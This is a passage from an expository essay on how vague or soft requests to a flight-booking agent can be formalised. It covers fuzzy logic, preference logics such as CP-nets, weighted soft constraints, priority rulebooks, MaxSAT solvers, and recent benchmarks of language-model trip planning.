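A company might advertise that its agent satisfies every request to at least 0.7. This is an exact promise once the slopes and the rule for "and" are fixed. Under the minimum rule, a booking that is "reasonable and cheap" to at least 0.7 takes at most 5 hours and 12 minutes and costs at most €160. Flight C meets both limits, but none of the five flights reaches 0.7 under the product rule or Łukasiewicz's rule. A customer who knows only the number 0.7 can't tell which promise the company is making.

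She might easily read it as a probability, but it doesn't mean that she has a 70% chance of being happy with the flight, or that 70% of customers would accept it. Nor does it mean that 70% of bookings go well. A model checker's result covers the worst run, so all the bookings in the model must reach the threshold. (The real system may of course behave in ways that the model leaves out.)

A system can also score high while completely failing one part of the request. In the grant formula, a system that never keeps a grant for the second step still scores 0.75, because that part has only a quarter of the weight. A designer who considers the second step essential should make it a separate hard constraint. Two scores of 0.7 from different formulas may not be equally good, because each depends on its formula's curves and weights.

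### From gearboxes to careful drivers

Fuzzy logic has had its greatest practical success in controlling machines. A fuzzy controller has a short list of rules, such as "if the gap is short, brake at 4 metres per second squared" and "if the gap is comfortable, don't brake". If the gap is short to degree 0.25 and comfortable to degree 0.75, a common method takes the weighted average and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. As the gap shrinks, the braking increases smoothly, without the jerk that a sharp boundary between "short" and "comfortable" would cause. Engineers demonstrated fuzzy controllers in the 1970s. By the early 1990s, they were stabilising the picture in Matsushita's camcorders and controlling the automatic transmission of the 1994 Honda Accord. *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1994) notes, however, that Honda's brochures referred to the transmission's "grade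 logic".

A more recent use comes closer to the problem of vague requests. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within a lane at up to 130 km/h. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and the standard for its behaviour is partly what "a competent and careful human driver" would manage. Engineers can't run these phrases as computer tests, so an annex to the regulation gives two possible performance models, which are simulated drivers. When another car suddenly cuts in during a test scenario, the automated system must avoid a crash if the simulated driver would have avoided it.

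One of the two is the fuzzy safety model. Its developers objected that other models assume a driver who either does nothing or brakes fully, whereas a careful driver anticipates danger and slows down early. Their model gives each situation a degree of danger, which is 0 if the gap leaves enough room to stop comfortably, 1 if only hard braking would be enough, and rises steadily in between. The simulated driver brakes gently when the degree is low and harder as it rises.

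The degrees help predict what a careful driver would do, but the final verdict is still yes or no, because the simulated driver either hits the other car or doesn't. The regulation also sets fixed limits. For instance, a passenger car travelling at 60 km/h under the system's control must normally stay at least 26.7 metres behind the car in front.

A computable standard can still be the wrong one. When researchers replayed 38 real near-crashes in simulation, both of the regulation's models behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one generally braked later than the drivers had. A regulator can at least test a formula this way, and change it if it describes a driver less careful than the law intended.

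### Does the logic deserve the credit?

The computer scientist Charles Elkan accepted that fuzzy controllers worked but doubted that fuzzy logic was the reason. In the first version of *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1993), he argued that the logic's weaknesses had done no harm because the controllers were so simple. The 1994 version appeared in *IEEE Expert* with replies from supporters and critics.

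Elkan pointed out that a typical fuzzy controller has fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. No rule uses another rule's conclusion, and engineers adjust the numbers until the machine works well. He thought that any system of simple rules with adjustable numbers could do the same job. Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center replied that fuzzy sets deserved credit for the small number of rules, because each fuzzy rule covers a wide range of situations and the controller blends neighbouring rules. Elkan agreed that blending was useful, but noted that the number of rules still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

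Elkan's best-known argument is a theorem about sentences that are equivalent in classical logic, such as "it is not the case that A is reasonable and B is not" and "B is reasonable, or neither A nor B is". Both amount to "if A is reasonable, so is B". Fuzzy logic with the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or" can give them different degrees. If A is reasonable to degree 0 and B to degree 0.25, the first sentence gets 1 and the second gets 0.75. Elkan proved that if two sentences of these forms must always get the same degree, then any two statements either have the same degree or have degrees that add up to 1. Since some statements are wholly false, every statement must then have degree 0 or 1.

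Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that nobody in the field accepts the equivalence. It depends on the law of excluded middle, the principle that "B is reasonable or B is not reasonable" must be true, and fuzzy logic gives that sentence a truth value of only 0.75. Their reply successfully defends the logic's consistency, but Elkan's answer was more practical. He thought that someone compiling a set of rules could easily swap one side of the equivalence for the other without noticing. An agent that rewrote its user's conditions in this way could change a flight's score, even though the two versions are equivalent in classical logic. Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) later gave simpler proofs in *On Elkan's theorems* to clarify what the theorems show.

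Another part of the dispute concerned what the numbers measure. Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel imagined that John Doe's plane has crashed and nobody knows whether he survived. If "John Doe is alive" gets 0.5, then "John Doe is dead" also gets 0.5, and so does "John Doe is both dead and alive" under the minimum rule, though a sensible person would call that impossible. Dubois, Prade and Smets handled this kind of example with a separate theory, possibility theory, because someone who doesn't know whether John Doe is alive is uncertain about a statement that is either true or false. They used degrees of truth for statements such as "John is tall", which can be partly true even when everyone knows his height.

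An agent needs to distinguish degrees of truth from uncertainty to tell a middling 6-hour flight from an unreliable connection. But Elkan doubted that anyone could always separate the two. He suggested that the degree to which a 1.80-metre man is tall might be the probability that someone who knew only his height would call him tall. If so, a survey could supply the numbers, but they would describe a population of speakers and might fit a particular user badly.

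Elkan also looked for evidence that fuzzy logic worked outside control. He searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no report of an expert system in real use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic for reasoning under uncertainty. Expert systems were programs that applied large stores of specialist knowledge to tasks such as diagnosis. Dubois, Prade and Smets named five counterexamples. Elkan checked them and found a medical system in clinical trials, but none that its developers had described as deployed. His search ended more than thirty years ago, so it is weak evidence of what is possible now. Elkan's argument also depends on a sharp distinction between controllers and expert systems, which Serchuk rejects in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*. Serchuk adds that this doesn't vindicate fuzzy logic, whose supporters still have to explain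 why it is the right way to represent vagueness.

The exact numbers may matter less than either side assumed. In his reply to Elkan, B. Chandrasekaran recalls an experiment with Mycin, a medical expert system that attached certainty factors to its rules. Two researchers replaced these with much coarser values, and Mycin solved the same cases just as well, because its medical knowledge usually pointed strongly to one answer. Similarly, all three rules for "and" reject A, B and E by wide margins, and small changes to the slopes wouldn't change that. C and D are harder to separate. The product puts C ahead by about 0.01, and there is no reason to trust a number derived from the word "reasonable" to that accuracy.

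The minimum needs less precision, because it depends only on the order of the degrees. Using it to choose between C and D requires knowing whether 5 hours is "reasonable" to a higher degree than €190 is "cheap". A user could perhaps answer that, but she would find it much easier to say which flight she prefers.

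## Stating what is better without numbers: preference logics

Many soft phrases in requests are comparisons. "Preferably direct", "ideally in the evening" and "the cheaper the better" don't describe any single flight, so no flight makes them true or false. If every available flight has a stop, an agent that books one hasn't gone against "preferably direct". On this view, it is a mistake to look for the boundary of "cheap" or to measure its degree of truth, because the user only wants to convey which flights she prefers to others. Preference logics are formal languages for stating such preferences without numbers.

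### Other things being equal

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson once told his wife that "a round table is better than a square one". In a passage quoted in *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004), he explains that he meant a round table is better than a square one of much the same height, wood and price, not that any round table is better than any square one. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") preference.

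The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built a logic around this clause in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Write *p* > *q* for "the user prefers *p* to *q*", where *p* and *q* are conditions such as "the flight is direct". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) entry lists his five principles, which in simplified form are:

- **Asymmetry:** if *p* > *q*, then not *q* > *p*.
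- **Transitivity:** if *p* > *q* and *q* > *r*, then *p* > *r*.
- **Expansion:** *p* > *q* amounts to preferring *p* without *q* to *q* without *p*.
- **Distribution:** someone who prefers flying to "bus or train" prefers it to the bus and also to the train.
- **Amplification:** if *p* > *q*, the preference holds when some unrelated condition *r* is true of both options, and also when it is false of both.

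Amplification is the "other things being equal" clause. Suppose the user prefers direct flights to indirect ones and daytime departures to departures before dawn. A direct daytime flight ranks above a direct pre-dawn flight, since both are direct. The direct pre-dawn flight ranks above an indirect pre-dawn flight, since both leave before dawn. By transitivity, the direct daytime flight ranks above the indirect pre-dawn one. An agent can therefore rank two flights that differ in both ways, although the user stated a preference about each difference separately.

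Von Wright gave rules for rewriting such sentences but no account of what makes them true. van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, supply one. Their models contain a set of outcomes, ranked by how good they are, and their formulas list the conditions to hold equal. If Γ is that list, then

⟨Γ⟩φ is true at outcome *w* if some outcome *v* is at least as good as *w*, agrees with *w* on everything in Γ, and makes φ true.

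For a small model, suppose the user also needs a flight home after Thursday's meeting and ranks four possibilities, best first:

1. direct, Thursday evening
2. one stop, Thursday evening
3. direct, Friday morning
4. one stop, Friday morning

"Direct is better than one stop, other things being equal" is true if ⟨Γ⟩(one stop) is false at both direct outcomes, where Γ contains the time of the flight. At outcome 1, the formula is false because no other outcome is as good. Outcomes 1 and 2 are both better than outcome 3, but outcome 1 is direct, and outcome 2, which has a stop, doesn't count because it leaves on Thursday evening and outcome 3 doesn't. The formula is therefore false at outcome 3 too, so the preference holds. If Γ were empty, outcome 2 would count and the preference would fail, because the user doesn't rank every direct flight above every flight with a stop.

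Logicians disagree about what belongs in Γ. *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back* (Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson, 2010) compares several answers. Von Wright held equal whatever the sentence doesn't mention. Some later logicians held equal whatever doesn't affect the truth of the conditions being compared. The two rules give different results for "a direct flight, morning or evening, is better than one with a stop". On von Wright's rule, the time may vary because the sentence mentions it, so the sentence is false in the model above. On the later rule, the time is held equal because "morning or evening" covers every flight, so the sentence is true. Von Wright's rule probably fits this speaker better, since she would hardly have added "morning or evening" if it made no difference.

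Van Benthem and colleagues also found that transitivity can fail when Γ changes from one statement to the next. An agent that chains preferences should therefore store what the user was holding equal with each preference.

Preference logics can also distinguish preferences that hold "other things being equal" from those that hold "other things being normal". For example, someone who prefers red wine to white may still want white with fish. Her preference for red holds in normal circumstances and doesn't determine what she wants in unusual ones.

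### Three choices for the flight home

Three two-way choices give eight possible flights home, and ten give 1,024, too many for any user to rank. Boutilier and colleagues designed conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, to build a ranking from a few short statements. For each choice, the user names its parents, the other choices that affect her preference. She then fills in a conditional preference table, which ranks the choice's values for every combination of its parents' values.

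| Choice | Parents | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Route | none | direct over one stop |
| Time | none | Thursday evening over Friday morning |
| Seat | route | if direct, window over aisle; if one stop, aisle over window |

(With a connection to catch, she wants to get off the plane quickly.)

To find the best outcome, the agent goes through the network once, choosing parents before their children. It picks a direct flight, then Thursday evening, then a window seat, which the user prefers on direct flights. If the direct flights have sold out, it fixes the route at one stop and repeats the process, which gives Thursday evening and an aisle seat. This method takes one step per choice and works for any acyclic network. In an acyclic network, no choice depends on itself through a chain of parents.

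Comparing two given outcomes requires a different method, based on improving flips. An improving flip changes one choice to a value that the user prefers, given its parents, and leaves the rest unchanged. From "one stop, Friday morning, window", flipping the route gives "direct, Friday morning, window", and then flipping the time gives "direct, Thursday evening, window". In an acyclic network, one outcome is better than another exactly when a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first.

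The tables make a disappointing route count as worse than a disappointing seat, which the user never said and might not expect. With the time fixed, a direct flight in an aisle seat beats a one-stop flight in an aisle seat, even though she prefers the aisle only on the one-stop flight. This follows from making the seat preference depend on the route.

The network ranks 22 of the 28 pairs among the eight outcomes. It can't rank "direct, Friday morning, window" against "one stop, Thursday evening, aisle", because no flip makes the route or the time worse. The four-outcome ranking above puts Thursday evening ahead of the direct flight in such cases, but a user with the opposite priority could have filled in the three tables the same way. A CP-net ranks a pair only if the order is the same in every complete ranking that fits the tables, much as supervaluationists count a vague sentence as true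 only if it is true on every sharpening.

### What a program can check

Finding a chain of flips can be hard because an improving flip may make the target unreachable. In an example from *CP-nets*, someone prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers, a red shirt when the two match and a white shirt when they don't. A white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt can be improved by changing the jacket to black and then the shirt to white, which proves that the resulting outfit is better. A program that changed the trousers to black first could not reach that outfit, since no improving flip turns them white again.

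| Question | Acyclic network | Any network |
|---|---|---|
| Are the preferences consistent? | always | PSPACE-complete |
| Which outcome is best? | one sweep | NP-hard, and there may be none |
| Is one given outcome better than another? | fast for simple shapes, NP-hard in general | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a single flip improve this outcome? | fast | fast |

Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that both problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial space. The comparison is quick if each choice has two values and at most one parent, as in the flight home example.

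The last row of the table is of limited use to an agent. An outcome that no flip can improve is undominated, meaning that nothing is better, but the comparison includes flights that nobody sells. If the best combinations have sold out, the agent has to compare the remaining flights with one another, which brings back the harder question. If the agent only needs to show the user a list, it can use a fast method from Boutilier and colleagues that sorts options so that no option comes below one that it beats. Unranked pairs can appear in either order.

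Cyclic preferences can leave no best outcome. Apt, Rossi and Venable (2007), in *Comparing the notions of optimality in CP-nets, strategic games and soft constraints*, give an abstract example that could arise when one agent books flights for two colleagues. Ann wants to fly at the same time as Ben, but Ben wants to fly at a different time from Ann. If both are booked for the evening, moving Ben to the morning is an improvement. Moving Ann to the morning is then an improvement, as is moving Ben back to the evening and then Ann, which returns both to where they started. Boutilier and colleagues had difficulty finding sensible cyclic networks for a single person.

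Even one person's preferences can conflict. Suppose the user's only preferences are "on a direct flight I prefer a window seat" and "on a direct evening flight I prefer an aisle seat". The two statements conflict on direct evening flights. Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2009) point out in *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* that a program can often work around such a conflict, because some outcomes remain undominated. In this example, a window seat on a direct morning flight is undominated. Most listeners, though, would take the second statement as an exception to the first, which is the "other things being normal" reading. A consistency check is therefore most useful as a prompt to find out which reading the user intended.

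### "Failing that, one stop"

People also state preferences as fallbacks, such as "a direct flight, or failing that one stop". In 2004 Gerhard Brewka, Salem Benferhat and Daniel Le Berre published qualitative choice logic, which adds a connective for "or failing that" to ordinary logic. A direct flight satisfies the request with rank 1, and a one-stop flight with rank 2. A flight with two stops doesn't satisfy it at all, so the request contains a hard constraint as well as a preference.

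When there are several such requests, the preferred outcome is the one that satisfies more of them with rank 1, and rank 2 is used only to break ties. Suppose the user adds "Thursday evening, or failing that Friday morning". A direct flight on Friday and a one-stop flight on Thursday tie, with one first choice each. If she also asks for "a window seat, or failing that an aisle", a window seat on the Friday flight beats an aisle seat on the Thursday one, so her seat preference decides which day she flies. Although the logic has no numerical weights, counting first choices gives every wish equal importance.

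The logic also treats "failing that" as more exact than it is. If the last direct seat costs €900 and a one-stop flight costs €120, the logic still ranks the direct flight first, though many users would count a €900 direct flight as "failing".

Bienvenu and colleagues offer a more general language, in which the user can choose what to hold equal each time. A statement *p* ▷ *q* ‖ *F* means that any outcome with *p* is better than any outcome with *q* that agrees with it on everything in *F*. One line of the seat table becomes

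direct ∧ window ▷ direct ∧ aisle ‖ {time}.

If *F* is empty, the flights being compared don't have to match in any other respect. "Direct ▷ one stop ‖ ∅" therefore ranks every direct flight above every flight with a stop. Adding this line to the tables for the flight home reduces the unranked pairs from six to two. In both remaining pairs, one flight has the better time and the other has the better seat. Bienvenu and colleagues show that their language includes von Wright's logic, CP-nets and several extensions of CP-nets as special cases.

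### A ranking always has a top

All these languages can express which outcome is better, but not by how much. Suppose a user choosing among the original five flights prefers lower prices and shorter journeys, other things being equal. D beats E because it takes the same time and costs less. The other nine pairs remain unranked because the cheaper flight is always slower. The agent can therefore discard only E. Even A, which takes 14 hours, is undominated because no other flight is as cheap.

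If the user ruled out A by declaring that speed always matters more than price, the agent would have to book D even if C cost €1. Putting price first would make it book A to save €15 over B. To give up two hours for €40 but not for €1, she needs some measure of how much time and money are each worth to her.

Unlike "preferably direct", "reasonable" describes a single flight, so an agent shouldn't treat it only as a preference. If flight A is unreasonable and every other flight has sold out, A is at the top of any ranking of what is left, and an agent that only ranks flights will book it. A user who asked for a reasonable flight would want to hear that there wasn't one.

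### Incomparable, or only vaguely ranked?

Some pairs are unranked only because nobody asked the user about them. She may know, for example, that she would accept a stop to get home on Thursday. But she may also be unable to say which of C and D is better, even with all the facts.

*Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles, 2007) sets out the philosopher John Broome's 1997 analysis of such cases. Broome compares one fixed option, the standard, with a chain of options that get steadily better. Suppose the standard is D, at 3 hours and €190, and the chain consists of 5-hour flights at every price. At €50 the 5-hour flight is clearly better than D, and at €185 it is clearly worse. Somewhere in between, perhaps from €130 to €160, the user can't say which is better.

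The flights in this zone aren't exactly as good as D. If the one at €150 were, the one at €149 would be better than D and the one at €151 worse, and the zone would shrink to a single price. On the traditional view, the two options are incomparable: it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good. Broome argues that the comparison is vague instead:

1. "Better than D" has no sharp boundary. Near the cheap end of the zone, "this flight is better than D" is neither true nor false.
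2. Suppose that the flights in the zone are incomparable with D. Then "D is better than this flight" is false for all of them.
3. If it is false that D is better and not false that the flight is better, then the flight is better. Broome calls this the collapsing principle.
4. So the flights near the cheap end are better than D, which contradicts step 1.

Broome concludes that if the zone has vague edges, it must be vague throughout. To support the collapsing principle, he imagines awarding a prize to the better of two things. If it is false that D is better than the other flight, but not false that the other flight is better than D, the prize should plainly go to the other flight.

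Erik Carlson rejected the principle in 2004, and it seems to fail for some comparisons. Let "better all round" mean both cheaper and more comfortable. Suppose one flight is clearly cheaper than another, but it is a borderline case whether it is more comfortable. Then it is false that the more expensive flight is better all round, but not false that the cheaper one is. The principle would therefore make the cheaper flight better all round, even though it is still borderline whether it is more comfortable. The comparisons that a preference logic makes from "other things being equal" statements are often of this kind, so we can't use Broome's argument to show that their unranked pairs are vague. The argument may still work for "better" in the overall sense.

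Ruth Chang argues that options in the zone are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She starts with a 5-hour flight at €185, which is worse than D and so comparable with it, and lowers the price one euro at a time. In her view, a one-euro change can't make two comparable things incomparable, so the flights in the zone must be comparable with D too. Piggins and Salles note that this argument has the form of the sorites paradox and fails if "comparable" is vague. Chang thinks the word isn't vague but admits that her case is not decisive.

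Włodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par if some permissible rankings favour one and some favour the other. This is close to the supervaluationist treatment of "better", in which each sharpening of the word supplies a ranking. When the rankings disagree, "C is better than D" is false on Rabinowicz's account but neither true nor false on the supervaluationist one.

Under all of these accounts, an agent can't use the comparison to decide which flight to book, but the accounts suggest different next steps. If "better" is vague, the user can make it exact by deciding how much two hours are worth to her, and the ranking follows. If the flights are incomparable, she may already know everything she values and will just have to pick one.

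The agent can't treat C and D as equally good under any of the accounts. Suppose it holds a refundable booking on D at €190 and swaps it for C at €150, since neither is better. Later it swaps C for D again, now at €195, for the same reason. The user is back on her original flight and has paid €5 more. To find out whether she is indifferent or can't rank the flights, the agent can ask whether a €5 discount on one would settle the choice. It would if she were indifferent, but if she still can't choose, the agent should record the pair as unranked.

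## Solving with soft constraints

A user who can't say which of C and D is better may still be able to say what an hour of her time is worth. The agent can then convert travel time into euros and add it to the fare. "Travel as little as possible" becomes a soft constraint, a condition that an outcome may meet to a degree or break for a penalty. A program called a solver then searches for the outcome with the lowest total.

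### Constraints with ratings

Constraint satisfaction is a standard method for problems in which several choices have to fit together. In *Arc consistency for soft constraints*, Cooper and Schiex define such a problem by its variables, the values each variable can take, and constraints that list the permitted combinations of values. A solution gives every variable a value and breaks no constraint.

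Suppose the user also needs a flight home, and can leave on Thursday evening for €160 or on Friday morning for €90. The variables are the outward flight, with values A to E, and the flight home. If she allows 8 hours for the outward journey and €300 for both fares, four of the ten combinations remain: B with either flight home, and C or D with the Friday one. An agent that booked C without looking ahead would commit her to staying until Friday. With a budget of €190, no combination would remain, and the method cannot express that €200 is only slightly too much.

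Stefano Bistarelli, Ugo Montanari and Francesca Rossi introduced a general framework for softer problems in 1995. Bistarelli and Rossi write in *Semiring-based soft constraints* that they wanted all the varieties to share the same basic properties, so that researchers could compare them easily. *Semiring-based constraint satisfaction and optimization* (Bistarelli, Montanari and Rossi, 1997) builds the framework on a c-semiring, a set of ratings with two operations, written × and +, which need not be ordinary multiplication and addition.

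Each constraint gives every combination of its variables' values a rating. The × operation combines the ratings that one outcome gets from different constraints. The + operation compares ratings, with *b* at least as good as *a* exactly when *a* + *b* = *b*. The worst rating is **0** and the best is **1**. Combining any rating with **0** gives **0**, so one constraint can rule out an outcome, and combining a rating with **1** leaves it unchanged. The order in which a program combines ratings doesn't matter. × also distributes over +, so a solver can drop the worse of two partial solutions before finishing either.

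Different choices of ratings and operations produce familiar kinds of problem. *ConArg* (2012), which describes software for analysing arguments, sets out several of them.

| Kind of problem | Ratings | Combine (×) | Compare (+) | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | false or true | and | or | false | true |
| Fuzzy | 0 to 1 | minimum | maximum | 0 | 1 |
| Probabilistic | 0 to 1 | multiplication | maximum | 0 | 1 |
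| Weighted | costs from 0 to ∞ | addition | minimum | ∞ | 0 |

The fuzzy row is the calculation that selected C by the minimum rule. In a weighted problem, an infinite penalty for violating a constraint makes it a hard constraint.

Some ratings may be impossible to compare. An agent could rate each flight by a pair of numbers, its price and its duration, which would leave A, B, C and D unranked, as in a preference logic. Domshlak and colleagues note that if every two ratings are comparable, the framework is equivalent to valued constraint satisfaction, a framework from the same period.

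Cooper and Schiex describe a choice that designers of valued problems must make about the operation that combines ratings. It can ignore repetition, so that counting the same violation twice doesn't change the total, or it can be strictly monotonic, so that an improvement on one constraint always improves the total unless another constraint has already ruled the outcome out. No operation does both when there are more than two possible ratings. Taking the maximum violation ignores repetition, as the fuzzy minimum does, while the sum is strictly monotonic and counts a repeated requirement twice.

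### A price for each hour

Suppose the user treats 3 hours as unavoidable and puts a price of *r* euros on each hour beyond that. The soft constraint then adds *r* times the extra hours to the fare.

| Flight | Total cost | At €15 an hour | At €20 an hour | At €25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 + 11*r* | €260 | €315 | €370 |
| B | 110 + 4*r* | **€170** | **€190** | €210 |
| C | 150 + 2*r* | €180 | **€190** | €200 |
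| D | 190 | €190 | **€190** | **€190** |
| E | 420 | €420 | €420 | €420 |

B wins if an hour is worth €15, and D wins if it is worth €25. At €20, B, C and D tie. C never wins alone, because it beats B only above €20 and beats D only below €20.

This is because going from B to C saves two hours for €40, and going from C to D saves two more hours for another €40. If the first two hours are worth the money, so are the next two, so a user with a constant hourly rate never has a reason to prefer C to both of the others. If C cost €149, it would win at rates between €19.50 and €20.50. At €160 it wouldn't win at any rate, even though no other flight would be both cheaper and faster. If we plot the flights by duration and price, a weighted sum can't select any flight that lies above the straight line between two others. The fuzzy minimum, which counts only each option's worst shortfall, tends to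 favour compromises like C.

Someone can reasonably prefer C, because the seventh hour of a journey may bother her more than the fourth. In that case, the price of an hour should rise as the journey gets longer. If the agent charges €5 times the square of the extra hours, C costs €170, while B and D cost €190 each. This is still a weighted problem, because a soft constraint may attach any cost to any duration. An agent that uses a constant rate assumes, whatever the rate, that each extra hour bothers the user equally.

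### When the worst rating hides the rest

The minimum has its own weakness, since it ignores differences in every rating except the worst. Suppose the airline adds flight F, which takes 5 hours like C but costs €100. On the earlier slopes, both flights are reasonable to degree 0.75, while C is cheap to degree 0.75 and F to degree 1. Both flights have a minimum of 0.75, so the agent may pay €50 more for a journey of the same length. Researchers call this the drowning effect.

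*Refinements of the maximin approach to decision-making in fuzzy environment* accepts the minimum as natural for constraints that can't compensate for one another, but calls the resulting ranking very coarse and proposes two refinements. The first ignores the constraints on which two options score the same and compares their minimums over the rest, so F beats C by 1 to 0.75. The second, a lexicographic ordering, sorts each option's ratings from worst to best and compares the lists at the first position where they differ, so F's (0.75, 1) beats C's (0.75, 0.75).

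Neither repair lets a large gain make up for a small loss, so both would still choose C over D at €151.

### Priorities that no saving can override

Sometimes a user doesn't want to give up a stronger preference to satisfy weaker ones. In 1992 Alan Borning, Bjorn Freeman-Benson and Molly Wilson published a theory of constraint hierarchies, which programmers have used to lay out windows and buttons on a screen. Each constraint gets a strength, such as required, strong or weak. The solver satisfies the required constraints, then does as well as it can on the strong ones, and uses the weak ones only to choose among the remaining outcomes.

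For the flight, "land before 14:00" could be required, "take at most 5 hours" a strong preference and "cost as little as possible" a weak one. The agent would book C. If C, D and E sold out, it would still find a flight, whereas an agent with a hard 5-hour limit would find none. Its choice would depend on how the designer measures violations of the limit. A and B both exceed 5 hours, so if the solver records only whether a flight breaks the limit, they tie and the agent books A, which is €15 cheaper. If the solver counts the hours over the limit, the agent books B, which is 2 hours over, while A is 9 hours over.

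In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a similar system at nuTonomy, a maker of self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules, though it may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly than the other does, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If every pair is ranked, this is the lexicographic method.

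They pay particular attention to what a car should do once it has to break a rule. A function that gives 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise makes all speeding equally bad. They suggest instead measuring how long the car speeds, perhaps multiplied by how far it exceeds the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash at least slows down.

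In one of their examples, a car can't stop in time for an obstacle but can swerve across a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car swerves. If swerving would cause a crash with an oncoming vehicle, the designer can split the collision rule in two and rank "cause no collision for which this car is at fault" above the rule against other collisions. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

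Leaving two rules unranked is like leaving a word vague. In another example, one path keeps to the lane but passes close to an obstacle, while the other gives the obstacle more room but crosses the lane boundary. Neither path is better until someone ranks lane-keeping against clearance. Developers can add such a ranking later, for instance to follow local law, without reversing any strict preference the rulebook already implies.

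In a rulebook, no outcome counts as infeasible, because a moving car has to do something even when every option is terrible. A booking agent, however, can usually buy nothing and report back, so its designer should include "book no flight" among the outcomes and rank it above unacceptable flights such as A.

A strict priority for speed would still make the agent pay any amount to save a minute. Designers can avoid this by ranking the rules equally and combining them in a weighted sum, as Censi and colleagues allow, but then they again have to decide how much money an hour is worth.

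### Finding the optimum and proving it

A program can easily compare two given outcomes under soft constraints, since it only has to compute both totals. Finding the best outcome overall is NP-complete, according to Domshlak and colleagues. For CP-nets without cycles, finding the best outcome is easy but comparing two outcomes is hard. Domshlak and colleagues therefore proposed translating such a network into soft constraints, which makes comparisons fast and keeps every preference that follows from the user's statements. The translation also ranks pairs that the statements left open.

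Solvers avoid checking every combination by calculating unavoidable penalties. Suppose the €300 budget becomes soft, with a penalty of €1 for each euro over it. Flight E exceeds the budget by €210 with the Friday flight home and by €280 with the Thursday one. Cooper and Schiex's method assigns the unavoidable €210 to E itself and subtracts it from both combinations, leaving €0 and €70. The subtraction prevents the €210 from being counted twice, so the totals stay the same. The solver can now discard E without considering flights home if it has already found a solution with a total penalty of €210 or less.

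Another common method is maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT, which uses only statements that are true or false. In the weighted version, a solver must satisfy every hard clause and tries to minimise the total weight of the soft clauses it breaks. At €15 an hour, the choice among B, C and D looks like this:

- hard: book B or C or D;
- soft: don't book B (weight 170), don't book C (weight 180), don't book D (weight 190).

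*Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) describes two ways to search. In solution-improving search, the solver finds any solution, say D at 190, and keeps looking for one with a lower cost until none exists. Here it would find C, then B, and then prove that nothing costs less than 170. Core-guided search starts by assuming that every soft clause can be satisfied. This assumption contradicts the hard clause, so the solver must break at least one soft clause, at a cost of at least 170. It relaxes its assumptions by that much and finds B.

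Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers also accept arithmetic, so a programmer can write "price + 15 × (hours − 3)" directly. Some, such as Microsoft's Z3, can minimise such an expression as well as check whether it can stay below a given value.

Some solvers also produce a proof that their answer is optimal. A separate, much simpler program can check this proof and so catch a wrong answer caused by a bug in the solver. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) deals with problems that have several objectives. In such a problem, price and time could stay separate, and C would be one of the undominated answers.

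A proof of optimality applies only to the problem as written. With an hour valued at €15, the solver can prove that B is optimal, and at €25 it can prove that D is. Both proofs are correct, but they aren't evidence of how much the user values an hour.

### A language model writes, a solver solves

Most users will never write a soft constraint, so researchers have language models do it for them. *Embark Now* (2026) describes one such system, by Hao and colleagues (2025), in which a language model turns travel requests into SMT problems. The survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) lists others that pass the translated request to an automated planner or a mathematical optimiser.

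The case for using a solver is that language models plan poorly without one. *WorldTravel* (2026) tested ten models on 150 trips with more than 15 linked timing constraints on average. The best model produced a workable plan for 32.67% of the trips when given the details as text, and for 19.33% when it read them from screenshots of web pages. Success rates collapsed when trips had more than about ten constraints.

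Agents also stop searching too early when they do find workable plans. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 281 trips to US national parks to plan, each with hard constraints and an exact goal, such as the lowest price or the most items from a wish list. In one task, a hiker wants the cheapest six nights near Death Valley for at most $1,400. Fifty-one packages meet all the conditions, and the cheapest costs $1,062.60. Over five runs, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, recommended an acceptable plan in 68% of tasks but one from the top tenth of acceptable plans in only 40%. The paper reports a gap of about 20 percentage points for all the models in its main comparison.

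This gap arose mostly because the agents hadn't looked at enough offers. Vague language can't explain it, because "cheapest" was exact and a program could check the answer. Asked for the cheapest trip to Yellowstone at any time in August, Claude Sonnet 4 searched two dates, while GPT-5 tried weekdays across the whole month. A solver would help an agent choose among the offers it has collected, but the solver's proof of optimality wouldn't cover a cheaper hotel that the agent never looked up.

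The translation can also fail. Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, asked models to write MaxSAT problems from English descriptions and compared the results with reference versions that the models couldn't see. On scheduling problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro never reached an optimal answer when answering directly, but did so in 59% of cases when it first planned the translation and then used a solver. Its success rate with this method was 96% on problems without preferences, and 56%, 48% and 36% on the three sets with preferences.

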